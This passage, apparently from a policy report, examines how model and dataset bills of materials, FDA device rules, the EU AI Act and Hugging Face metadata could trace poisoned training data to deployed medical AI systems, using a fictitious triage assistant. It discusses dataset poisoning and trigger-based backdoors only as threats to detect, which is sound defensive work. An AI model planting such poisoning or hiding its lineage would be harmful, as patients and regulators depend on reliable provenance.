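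PCCPs weaken the chain further. Under section 515C, only the version that FDA cleared before any changes under the plan can serve as a predicate. If the nodule detector has been retrained five times, a competitor's submission still has to refer to the original. This rule makes sense for FDA, which reviewed only the original, but the predicate may behave differently from the product now sold under the same name.

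Device records also have an advantage over AI model records, because a 510(k) applicant must name a predicate. However useful that link is, FDA has it for every device cleared this way, so a search can rely on it being there.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Neither predicates nor PCCPs cover a device whose maker doesn't control the model inside it. FDA took up this problem on 18 August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices whose models produce new text, images or other content. The paper states that it is not draft or final guidance, and that it does not address whether FDA already has the legal power to do what it discusses. According to Covington, formal policy could be months or years away. For AI devices in general, FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the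 main guidance followed years later.

It is unclear how many generative AI devices are already on sale. The Congressional Research Service wrote that FDA did not appear to have authorised any. But the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), cites a language model function from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational surface over a fixed protocol, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as a generative AI device.

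The paper has 26 questions for the public. It begins with a way of grading risk on two scales. The first is what the software does, which ranges from giving general information, to directing someone to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision or entirely on its own. The second is the harm a wrong output could cause. According to Innolitics, advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low and advice on adjusting insulin ranks high, though both are only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't lower its rank.

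FDA is considering a testing approach that resembles how doctors qualify. A maker would first test the device on benchmarks of safety, clinical skill and reliability, as well as planning if the device can carry out multi-step tasks. The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. This could mean testing on past patients' data, running the device silently alongside clinicians ("shadow deployment"), or conducting a prospective clinical study. The maker would test the finished device in the form people will use, not just the foundation model.

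FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, strongly favours this and argues that a study before sale measures only one frozen version. The monitoring would include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review samples of real outputs, and watching for declining performance. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed this, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do it.

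### When the model changes without the device maker

A generative AI device can change in three ways, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The device maker may update or retrain it, the model may keep evolving, or another company may update the foundation model on which the device is built. FDA's options for controlling changes range from a note in the maker's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

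Question 24 concerns foundation models from other companies. A hospital might use an advice tool that sends each patient's symptoms to a model on another company's servers. If that company replaces the model without telling the tool's maker, the maker has altered nothing itself and the tool's SBOM may look the same. The maker doesn't decide whether a new 510(k) is needed because it doesn't know about the change. The 2017 questions all start from a change that the maker knows about.

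Lenz finds a similar gap in the quality rules, which call for new verification after release when the design changes, even though the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct change. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) may not close this gap. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that such a plan specifies changes in advance, which is hard for generative AI. It must be harder still when another company makes the changes on its own schedule.

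FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. A contract could require the developer to notify the device maker of changes or to keep serving a fixed version. Keeping a fixed version, known as version pinning, lets the device maker decide when to switch, at least until the developer retires the old version.

The technical option that Innolitics has promoted since 2024 is to rerun a performance test every night. Some arithmetic shows what this can and can't do. Suppose the test has 500 cases and the tool has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly, with its answers varying from night to night. The nightly score will then have a standard deviation of

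√(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If the developer's update lowers accuracy to 88%, one night's score won't reliably show it. The average of 14 nights has a standard deviation of about 0.36 points, so the fall would be obvious after two weeks. A large drop would show up the next morning. A backdoor that needs a particular trigger would show up only if a test case happened to contain it.

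Unlike a test result, an update notice gives the device maker a date and a cause to investigate. Testing can measure whether the change did any harm, even when the maker received no notice.

### Foundation model master files

The device maker also needs to know about the foundation model it is building on. Question 25 concerns a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File, which would extend an existing FDA programme. Under that programme, a supplier sends FDA confidential information about its component and authorises particular device makers to refer to it. FDA's reviewers can read the file when they assess a device, but the device maker does not have to see it.

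FDA suggests that a model's file could cover:

- its architecture and the provenance of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways it fails in health care
- benchmark results, including results for different patient groups
- safety guardrails
- commitments to give notice of updates, and whether audit logs are available

A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Hall Render stresses that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective.

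Such files could help FDA respond to a poisoned dataset. If researchers found that someone had tampered with a public collection of medical text, FDA could search the master files for it, list the models trained on it and then list the device submissions that refer to those models. No SBOM or predicate chain allows this search today. The search would work only if developers had named their datasets precisely, the submissions identified the model version and the files were up to date. An entry such as "publicly available web data" would satisfy a loose reading of "training data provenance", but it would not show whether a model was trained on the tampered collection.

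Hospitals would gain less because, as with SBOMs under section 524B, they would depend on FDA or the device maker to pass on a warning. A commitment to give notice of updates is also only a promise about future records. If the notice goes to FDA alone, the company running the device may still learn of the change from its nightly test.

### Why a model developer would disclose

FDA's paper acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose", as quoted by Innolitics. Innolitics argues that disclosure could help them sell models, because device makers want an easier review and a developer that publishes the right information, or files it with FDA, has an advantage. Hall Render adds that one file could serve many device makers and save them from submitting the same material repeatedly.

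Developers' recent disclosures give some reason to doubt that they would put enough information in a master file. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and the addition of companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The index also measures public disclosure, and a company might tell FDA in confidence what it won't tell competitors. Still, tracing would depend most on training data provenance, which is among the things developers are least willing to reveal.

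The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing health care providers asked FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That is a good argument against leaving evaluation to doctors, but it is weaker for a device maker that rents its model from someone else and can't inspect the training data.

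The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supported grading risk on two scales but asked for objective criteria and worked examples, so that manufacturers would grade similar devices the same way. It opposed turning the two scales into a new classification system, and it wanted FDA to test performance on specific tasks instead of general "competency". The Chamber represents both device manufacturers and foundation model providers, whose interests differ because manufacturers would benefit from information that providers would have to disclose.

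In an earlier round of comments, stakeholders had already disagreed about whether FDA needs new tools. After the agency's advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2024, the industry group AdvaMed argued that existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated pathways (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

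If master files remain voluntary, their use will depend largely on whether device makers can insist on them. A large manufacturer choosing between two similar models could make a file a condition of the contract, but a small company whose product works well on only one model has no such leverage. FDA could give developers a reason to file by asking for more testing when a device's foundation model has no file. The burden of that testing would fall first on the device maker, though, and would affect the developer only if it started to lose customers.

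## What a bill of materials for a model or dataset would record

FDA could learn a lot about one model from a Foundation Model Device Master File, but hundreds of these files would be hard to search if every developer used its own wording. A model bill of materials (also called an AIBOM or an SBOM for AI) records a model's parent models, training data, training steps and software in standard fields that a program can search. A dataset bill of materials does the same for a dataset's sources, versions, processing steps and parent datasets.

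### The G7 minimum elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a list of 50 minimum elements for an SBOM for AI, grouped into seven clusters. Cybersecurity agencies from all seven countries wrote the list with the European Commission. It supplements the minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs, because AI systems contain ordinary software too.

| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
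|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, version, date and signature |
| System | 9 | The whole product, including its components, producer, data flows and area of use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, hash, design, training methods and licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's name, identifier, hash, content, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
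| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list |
| Security | 4 | Safeguards, certifications, the producer's security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The metadata cluster largely matches CISA's fields for ordinary SBOMs. In the system cluster, the component list can include databases, so it could cover documents a chatbot looks up while answering. The data flow element covers outside services the system calls. No element specifically covers the instructions an operator gives the model before each conversation.

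The model cluster identifies a model well, with separate elements for the name, identifier, version, date, producer, licence and hash of the weights. If one company pretrained the model and another fine-tuned it, both can be listed as producers. An author without access to the weights, perhaps because the model runs on another company's servers, should enter the hash as unknown.

A model's lineage goes in the model description, a free-text element that also covers its capabilities, limitations and software libraries. The group's examples of lineage include the earlier model that a developer fine-tuned or distilled, and any known derivatives. An author could fill in the element with the parent's exact name and version, or with only "builds on our partner's base model". The metadata cluster has a more structured alternative, a relationship for recording that one component is largely derived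 from another. But the group explains it with software examples, such as a project that began as a copy of another, and doesn't tell authors to use it for a model's parents.

Authors can also supply much of the information as links. The element for training properties covers methods such as supervised learning and fine-tuning, and the group's example entry for it is a link to existing documentation. Linking saves work, but the linked page can change or disappear, and it need not follow any particular format.

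The dataset cluster covers where the data came from, who created the dataset, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled it. For synthetic data, it also covers how the data was generated. An author can name another dataset from which this one largely derives. The cluster has no version element, so an author has to rely on the hash or on an identifier such as a web address, and the data at that address may change.

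A second omission is that no named element links a model to the datasets it was trained on. The dataset description can include whether a dataset was for pretraining or fine-tuning, but in a product with three models and six datasets, that may not be enough to tell which model was trained on which dataset.

The elements are voluntary. The group warns that an SBOM for AI does little for security unless organisations connect it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. The group discussed an element for how autonomously a system makes decisions but left it out for now.

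### SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 list doesn't define a file format. The two main candidates for one are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP. Both were first designed for ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

SPDX divides its specification into profiles, each covering one subject, and added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open working group chose the fields from 103 candidates. The AI profile has 20 fields, five of them required, and the dataset profile has 18, six required. The group required few fields to encourage adoption. It postponed fields for configuration and deployment because that information was hard to capture.

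Interviews with ten practitioners suggest that this caution was sensible. An executive at a health care software company called traceability "a general mystery across the industry". An engineer at a start-up said that similar firms usually put off documentation, then lose time explaining their work to others.

SPDX stores a record as a graph of entries connected by named relationships. SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists these relationships, including `trainedOn` for a model and its dataset and `descendantOf` for a model and its parent. None of them is specific to a fine-tuned, merged or quantised copy. A developer can explain which kind of copy a model is in a field for training information, but SPDX's *informationAboutTraining* defines that field as plain text. The optional build profile offers more structure, because it can record a training or conversion step with its inputs, outputs and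 tools.

According to SPDX (2024), only the core profile is mandatory. The two conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* both concern a model's licence, so a record can satisfy them without naming a parent model or a training dataset. In *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, Bennet (2026) counts 76 relationship types in the new version's first release candidate, up from 59, and lists provenance among the improvements to existing profiles.

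CycloneDX 1.7, which Ecma International standardized as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), records a model's lineage separately from its training data. The model's record lists its parent models as ancestors. It also contains a model card that points to a separate entry for each training dataset.

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example of a text-to-speech model, version 2.0, that descends from version 0.9.0 of a base model. It lists the training dataset's version as "SNAPSHOT" and gives no hash. If an attacker had poisoned that dataset, an investigator could tell that the model was trained on it, but not whether the training came before or after the attack. The format allows a proper version number, but the example doesn't include one.

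### How model cards differ

A model card is a short document in which developers tell prospective users what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. It is mainly for people to read and normally describes one model without the product around it. A bill of materials is written for programs to read and links the model to everything else in the product.

SPDX records could supply 60% of the fields in existing model cards at a multinational software company that Rajbahadur and colleagues studied. The company also tried to produce SPDX records for other firms' models automatically, using websites and services such as the model repository Hugging Face. It could fill 40% of the fields this way, so someone would have to research the rest or leave them blank.

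*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would bring public documentation closer to a bill of materials. It includes a lineage field for the earlier models a model was derived from and how it was derived. It also recommends a separate entry for each use of a dataset in training, so a dataset used in both pretraining and fine-tuning appears twice. But the lineage field is optional, and the draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters, not a separate filter that screens the model's answers.

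| | G7 elements | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 | NIST draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | Part of a text description | Named relationship | List of ancestors | Optional field |
| Link from model to training data | No named element | Named relationship | Reference in the embedded model card | Recommended, with the training stage |
| Dataset version | No element | Version field | Version field | Required if outsiders can access the dataset |
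| Method of derivation | Part of a text description | Text, or a build record | Text, or a linked build record | Part of the lineage field |

Either file format could therefore hold a better lineage record than the G7 list calls for.

### A record for a hospital triage assistant

Suppose a hospital uses TriageDesk 2, which reads a nurse's note on a new patient and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. (All the names are fictitious.) Its supplier built it from Heron-Chat 1, which Heron's developer had made by instruction tuning its foundation model, Heron-Base 1. Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on examples of requests and good answers.

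The supplier trained a medical adapter on old triage notes, merged it into Heron-Chat and quantised the result so that it could run on the hospital's own computers. TriageDesk also searches the hospital's treatment protocols and adds relevant passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval.

| Entry | What it is | Made from | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Base 1 | Foundation model | None | Trained on CarePages v3, among others |
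| Heron-Chat 1 | Instruction-tuned model | Heron-Base 1 | Trained on ChatPairs v2 |
| TriageAdapter 1 | Medical adapter | Heron-Chat 1 | Trained on TriageNotes v4 |
| TriageModel 1 | Quantised copy with the adapter merged in | Heron-Chat 1, TriageAdapter 1 | No new training data |
| TriageDesk 2 | The hospital's system | TriageModel 1 | Retrieves from Protocols v7 |

Each model's entry would also give its producer, date, licence and hash. TriageModel 1's hash doesn't match any other model's, so only the "made from" column connects it to Heron. In the graph below, each arrow points from a source to something that uses it.

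```
CarePages v3     ChatPairs v2     TriageNotes v4                        Protocols v7
     |                |                  |                                   |
     v                v                  v                                   v
Heron-Base 1 --> Heron-Chat 1 --> TriageAdapter 1 --> TriageModel 1 --> TriageDesk 2
                      |                                     ^
                      +-------------------------------------+
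```

An SPDX bill of materials would record Heron-Base 1 as `trainedOn` CarePages v3 and Heron-Chat 1 as `descendantOf` Heron-Base 1. It could use `hasDataFile` to link TriageDesk to Protocols v7, because TriageDesk reads that dataset while running and no model was trained on it.

Now suppose researchers discover false medical advice that someone planted in version 3 of CarePages, a public collection of medical web pages. An investigator has records for TriageDesk and two other products. LetterWriter 4 runs Heron-Chat 1 unchanged. BedPlanner 1 runs a model trained on CarePages v4, from which the publisher had removed the false pages. To find out which systems descend from CarePages v3, the investigator would:

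1. Start a list containing only CarePages v3, using its hash to tell it apart from v4.
2. Add every entry that names something on the list as a source. This adds Heron-Base 1.
3. Repeat the search with the longer list. This adds Heron-Chat 1.
4. Repeat it again. This adds TriageAdapter 1, TriageModel 1 and LetterWriter 4.
5. Repeat it again. This adds TriageDesk 2, and a further round adds nothing.
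6. Remove everything except deployed systems, which leaves TriageDesk 2 and LetterWriter 4.

If R₀ contains only the suspect dataset, each round computes

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {x : x has a source in Rₖ}

and the search ends when Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ.

BedPlanner is missing from the list only because these records don't link v4 to v3. If the publisher had accurately recorded v4 as derived from v3, the search would also have returned BedPlanner. The publisher would then need something like a VEX statement to explain that v4 no longer contains the false pages.

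A missing link does more damage than an extra one. If Heron-Chat's record leaves out its parent, the search stops at Heron-Base 1 and returns no products, which the investigator could mistake for good news. Suppose each link in the graph has an independent 80% chance of being on record. To reach TriageDesk, the search needs three particular links and at least one of the two routes from Heron-Chat to TriageModel:

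0.8³ × [1 − (1 − 0.8)(1 − 0.8²)] ≈ 0.48

The search would miss TriageDesk slightly more than half the time, even though most of the links were on record.

### Where the likeness to an SBOM holds

Searching an infusion pump's SBOM for PackLib is useful because, in most software, the parts are separable and have stable identities, public databases list their faults, and the maker can replace a bad part.

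| Premise | Software library | Model weights | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts are separable | Usually | Only for adapters kept as separate files | Not after training |
| Parts have stable identities | Yes | Yes, for a file that the user holds | Only if the publisher keeps fixed versions |
| Public databases list faults | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| The maker can replace a bad part | Usually, with an update | By switching models and testing again | Usually only by retraining |

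The separability premise fails most clearly, because what Heron-Base learned from CarePages isn't in any one part of its weights. But this hardly matters for finding affected products. A bakery that can't remove bad flour from a loaf can still recall the right loaves if it recorded which sack went into which batch.

Good records can let a supplier remove some parts of a model even after they have been merged. Merging mixed the triage adapter into TriageModel's weights, but the supplier can rebuild the model without the adapter if it kept the original files and a record of the steps.

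There is more dispute about whether the parts have stable identities. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the static files in a traditional SBOM with AI components that change, such as retrained models and calls to outside services. Such changes are a serious problem when a model runs on another company's servers, because the buyer can't compute the model's hash and may not learn of an update. They are a much smaller problem for a downloaded weight file, which stays the same until somebody replaces it. Radanliev and colleagues identify a model by the hash of its file.

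Datasets are harder to identify because developers often filter or sample a public dataset before training, after which its hash no longer matches the published version's. Hashing every item separately would help, and the NIST draft has an optional field for a signed list of such hashes. An investigator could search these lists for one planted page, even if the datasets had different names. But the search would find only exact copies, and a developer that keeps its data secret probably won't publish the list.

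The third premise is about public catalogues. Datasets and model weights seem to have no widely used equivalent of the advisory that named PackLib, although researchers publish individual cases. One element of the G7 list links to databases of known vulnerabilities, but its example is the provider's own security page. The NIST draft's default template would require a dataset's documentation to include a risk analysis if someone had publicly traced harm to that dataset or a similar one. That would help a reader who already suspected the dataset, but not one looking for all suspect datasets.

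A catalogue will need agreed names and versions, but it can come later. Until then, anyone who finds a poisoned dataset can use the lineage records to work out which developers to warn.

The premise that a component can be replaced takes the most work to satisfy. Removing the influence of CarePages v3 could require Heron's developer to retrain Heron-Base and repeat the instruction tuning. The supplier would then have to retrain the adapter, merge and quantise the new model, and retest TriageDesk.

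The supplier could act sooner by moving to a model outside the affected part of the graph, or by restricting what TriageDesk does until a new version is ready. If the false pages had been in the retrieval documents instead, the hospital could have deleted them the same day. Devices can't always be patched either. If software support for a pump has ended, a hospital that knows the pump contains PackLib can still take it off the network.

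### What the EU AI Act requires

Unlike the G7 elements, the EU AI Act's documentation duties are binding, as Morgan Lewis notes in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). Article 53 sets these duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most foundation models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

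| Document | Who can see it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training process, computing power, energy use, and the provenance and selection of data |
| Information for downstream providers | Firms that build the model into their own AI systems | Capabilities, limitations, technical needs, and the type and provenance of data |
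| Summary of training content | The public | Main sources of the training data, following an official template |

Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The documentation they must produce is closer to a description of a model than to a bill of materials, since it doesn't have to include dataset hashes or a machine-readable graph.

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights and certain other information public, does not have to produce the first two documents unless the model poses systemic risk. If Heron-Base qualified, its developer would have to produce only the third, the public summary. Yet open models are the easiest for other developers to copy and alter, so their lineage is especially hard to reconstruct.

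The duties may also not reach companies further down the supply chain. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A small medical adapter would use far less. TriageDesk's supplier would instead come under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover triage of emergency patients and require technical documentation on the use of other companies' pretrained models.

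The public summary is the document most outsiders will see. In the Commission's template, developers give the model's name and version and, if they modified an earlier general-purpose model, that model's name. They also name large public datasets, defined as those making up more than 3% of the public data for a given type of content, such as text. For scraped websites, they list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content, with a lower threshold for small companies.

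These thresholds leave out much that an investigator would want. A developer that scraped 20 million domains would name only 2 million of them. Heron-Base's developer would not have to name CarePages v3 if it made up 1% of the public text in the model's training data. The template also allows general descriptions of commercially licensed datasets and doesn't require lists of individual documents or hashes. Retrieval documents such as Protocols v7 are outside its scope unless the model learns from them.

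File formats are not the main obstacle to fuller disclosure. Rajbahadur and colleagues found that SPDX could represent 13 of the 14 types of information that the Act requires for registering or testing high-risk systems. It could also represent everything they looked for in US and EU medical device rules, though some of it went into free-text fields that are hard to search.

The summary's purpose also explains some of its gaps. The Act describes it mainly as a way to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, exercise their rights. A publisher can learn a lot from a list of the largest sources, because they likely contain most of the copied material. The list may be less useful to someone tracing poisoned data, who may be looking for a few pages on an obscure website. The technical documentation might help to find those pages, but Article 53 gives the hospital no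 right to see it.

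## What public model repositories show about documented lineage

SPDX and CycloneDX can both record a model's parents and training data, but only if developers supply the information. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, is the best place to check whether they do. It held nearly three million models by July 2026. People who upload a model can write a model card and fill in fields for its licence, training datasets and base model (the platform's term for a parent). The base model field is optional, and *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that the platform has no mechanism for verifying what uploaders enter.

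### Bills of materials for 97,940 models

The largest test of what these repositories can supply comes from Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*. They started with 2,942,466 public models and kept the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. For each one they ran OWASP's generator, which collects whatever the repository provides, writes it as a CycloneDX record and scores the record out of 100:

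score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields present in category i / all fields in category i)

The weight w is 30 for the model card, 20 each for required fields, metadata and basic identification, and 10 for external links. P lowers the score if important fields are missing.

The average score was 54.31, and every model scored between 46.60 and 68.70. These scores overstate how complete the records are, because every model got 20 points for required fields, such as the format's name and the record's serial number, which the generator can fill in by itself. The model card category was on average only 19.51% complete.

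| Field | Records that contained it |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.70% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Information about training | 0% |

Seven model card fields were empty in all 97,940 records. This probably reflects the tool more than the developers, since describing intended use is one of the main purposes of a model card. The score also overstates documentation in some cases, because it gives placeholder descriptions the same credit as fuller ones. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder.

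None of the fields in the results names a parent model, so a high score isn't evidence of documented lineage.

Documentation varied with the type of model. By the study's counts, about 84% of image classifiers had a dataset listed, compared with 38% of text generators and 20% of image generators. The share with a dataset listed was 64.93% for models linked to a research paper and 35.35% for those without one. The 269 models with the top score came mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were quantised copies. The study didn't compare models by popularity.

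### How often developers name a parent

Popular models are more likely to have a parent on record. Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TensorDex*, needed to know which models were related so they could save storage space by keeping only the differences between them. They found usable information about a base model for 25.8% of 2,751,212 repositories in March 2026. The share was 45.7% among the most-downloaded fifth and below 12% among rarely downloaded models, which are the majority. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reports a declared base model for 29.6% of 1,922,385 models in August 2025.

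These rates understate how often developers record a parent model when there is one, because some models were trained from scratch. The correction may be small, since Lan and colleagues classify 99.6% of models as fine-tuned, but this is uncertain because three quarters of repositories don't name a parent. The rates also include some wrong entries, which make them too high. Users often copy metadata from another repository or edit it so that it no longer shows the true lineage.

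Even a correct entry may name an earlier ancestor instead of the model's immediate parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used a language model to read the cards of some 800,000 models and found useful information about the pretrained model for about 40% of them. A manual check of 500 cards suggested that fewer than half of those named the actual parent, while others named only the original foundation model. Suppose the medical adapter in the hospital triage example listed Heron-Base as its parent and left out Heron-Chat. A search for descendants of Heron-Base would still find the adapter. But if the poisoned data had entered during Heron-Chat's instruction tuning, the search would start from Heron-Chat and miss the adapter.

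### Family trees

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) joined the recorded links among 1.86 million models into family trees. Some trees were nearly 40 generations deep, but long chains were unusual. The data contained 191,072 fine-tuning links, 40,922 chains of two links and 10,965 chains of three. Missing records account for part of that decline, because one unrecorded link splits a long chain into two shorter ones. Models derived in two or more rounds also seem to have relatively few users. They receive 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

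In 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child model had a different licence from its parent, and the change was usually from restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the licence agreement, but when a child's licence differed, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack Gemma's restrictions on use. A child's licence is therefore poor evidence of its parent's terms.

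A derived model's card was also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Automation could still help document lineage, since a fine-tuning program has the name of the model it loaded and could record it more reliably than a busy developer.

One often-quoted statistic about missing documentation is unreliable. *modelDNA* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that more than 60% of models have no documented parentage, but the apparent source, *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025), gives that figure for models without a model card. The figure also conflicts with Laufer and colleagues' finding that 67.04% of models have cards.

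A repository may name a model's parent without recording what the developer did to it. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that over half the entries for licence and for method of derivation, such as fine-tuning or merging, were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from each model's configuration file and tags, which raised the number of chains with traceable methods from 31,795 to 131,788. These predictions help estimate how much is missing, but a hospital deciding whether to withdraw a particular model would want better evidence.

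### Audits of datasets and their licences

Researchers began auditing datasets on a large scale before they turned to whole model families. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the 1,858 datasets in 44 widely used fine-tuning collections back to their original sources. According to Jewitt and colleagues' summary, many datasets had no explicit licence, and some permissive labels were inconsistent with the underlying sources.

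Jewitt and colleagues traced 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset, a model trained on it and an application on GitHub. They looked closely at chains under three permissive licences, which let people reuse a work if they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it. Only 3.5% of the datasets and 4.2% of the models included the full licence text, compared with 91.9% of the applications.

Among the few datasets and models that had both the licence text and a copyright notice, the notice reached the next stage in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model, and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application. The first sample is small, and whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it is legally unsettled. Still, a copyright notice is a simple lineage record with a legal reason to preserve it, and it usually disappeared. A voluntary note about a parent model would probably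 not survive more often.

These chains came from an unusually well-documented minority, because only 7.1% of all the models declared a training dataset. Even a declared dataset can be hard to identify. The researchers could match only 10,193 of 12,514 distinct dataset references to a dataset on the platform. Laufer and colleagues found that the most common entry in the dataset field was "imagefolder", the name of a generic tool for loading a folder of pictures, which would not help an investigator trace which models were trained on a poisoned image collection.

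### How missing links compound

If developers record each parent link with probability p, independently of the other links, an investigator can trace a full chain of k links with probability pᵏ. At p = 0.6, which is higher than the measured rates, the probability of tracing a chain of four links is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13.

| Links on record | Basis | Chains of 2 fully traceable | Chains of 4 fully traceable |
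|---|---|---|---|
| 25.8% | All repositories, March 2026 | 6.7% | 0.4% |
| 45.7% | Most-downloaded fifth | 20.9% | 4.4% |
| 60% | Illustration | 36.0% | 13.0% |
| 90% | Illustration | 81.0% | 65.6% |

To make half of all four-link chains traceable, developers would have to record about 84% of links.

A search that starts from a poisoned dataset also requires a documented link from the dataset to the first model. At the August 2025 rates, the chance of tracing a dataset to a model and then through two further generations is 0.071 × 0.296² ≈ 0.006, or about one in 160.

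Links in a chain are probably not recorded independently, though, because careful developers tend to document all their models well and popular models have better records. Suppose developers record 90% of links in half the chains and 30% in the other half. The average is still 60%, but the share of four-link chains that are fully traceable is (0.9⁴ + 0.3⁴)/2 ≈ 0.33, not the 0.13 given by the simple formula. The formula can therefore underestimate traceability across the whole repository, though it would overestimate it for the poorly documented half, where fewer than one chain in 100 is fully traceable.

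Developers may record later links less often than earlier ones, which could have the opposite effect. Nobody seems to have directly measured the share of chains that are complete. Doing so would require knowing the true ancestry of a sample of models from another source, such as their developers' training records.

### Dependencies that a parent field leaves out

A complete record of a modern language model's parent models would still leave out most of what shapes it. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a system of AI agents that reads papers, model cards and code, then repeats the search for each model or dataset it finds. They applied it to four unusually well-documented releases and recovered 1,654 dependencies, in chains of up to eight steps. Only 28 (1.7%) were links through model weights, such as fine-tuning or merging. In another 350,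 an earlier model or dataset was used to generate, filter or otherwise process training data.

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, a small open model, on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. A classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected the pages, but SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention Llama. Such a filter passes no weights to the model, but a compromised one could let harmful examples into the training data of every model that uses the collection.

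The models' own developers did not know about some of the dependencies, so the work of tracing them explains the gaps more convincingly than deliberate concealment does. The researchers tried to build a complete graph by hand for comparison, but gave up after many hours on a single model. They used another AI model to check the evidence for each link, which does not measure how many dependencies the system missed. The system could also find only dependencies that somebody had published.

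### What closed developers disclose

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't upload the weights of their main commercial models to Hugging Face, so the repository studies can't measure those models' documentation. In *Model Maps*, Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) instead used technical reports to trace the ancestry of 15 open and closed model families by hand. For OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found 681 models, datasets and other sources joined by 1,357 dependencies. For Anthropic's Claude 4, they found 56 sources and 74 dependencies.

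The difference mostly reflects how much developers disclosed, not how simple the models' lineages were. Closed models had a higher proportion of unnamed sources, and a disproportionate share of their known dependencies concerned the benchmarks used to test them. But 14 of the 15 families, including ones their developers called fully open, had some dependencies with an unnamed source.

Claude 4 also shows why the developer's account matters. Anthropic reported that an early version repeated false information from text that Claude 3 had generated. The company had accidentally collected that text from the web and trained on it. An outsider might have noticed the resemblance to Claude 3's text, but could hardly have confirmed the cause without access to the training data.

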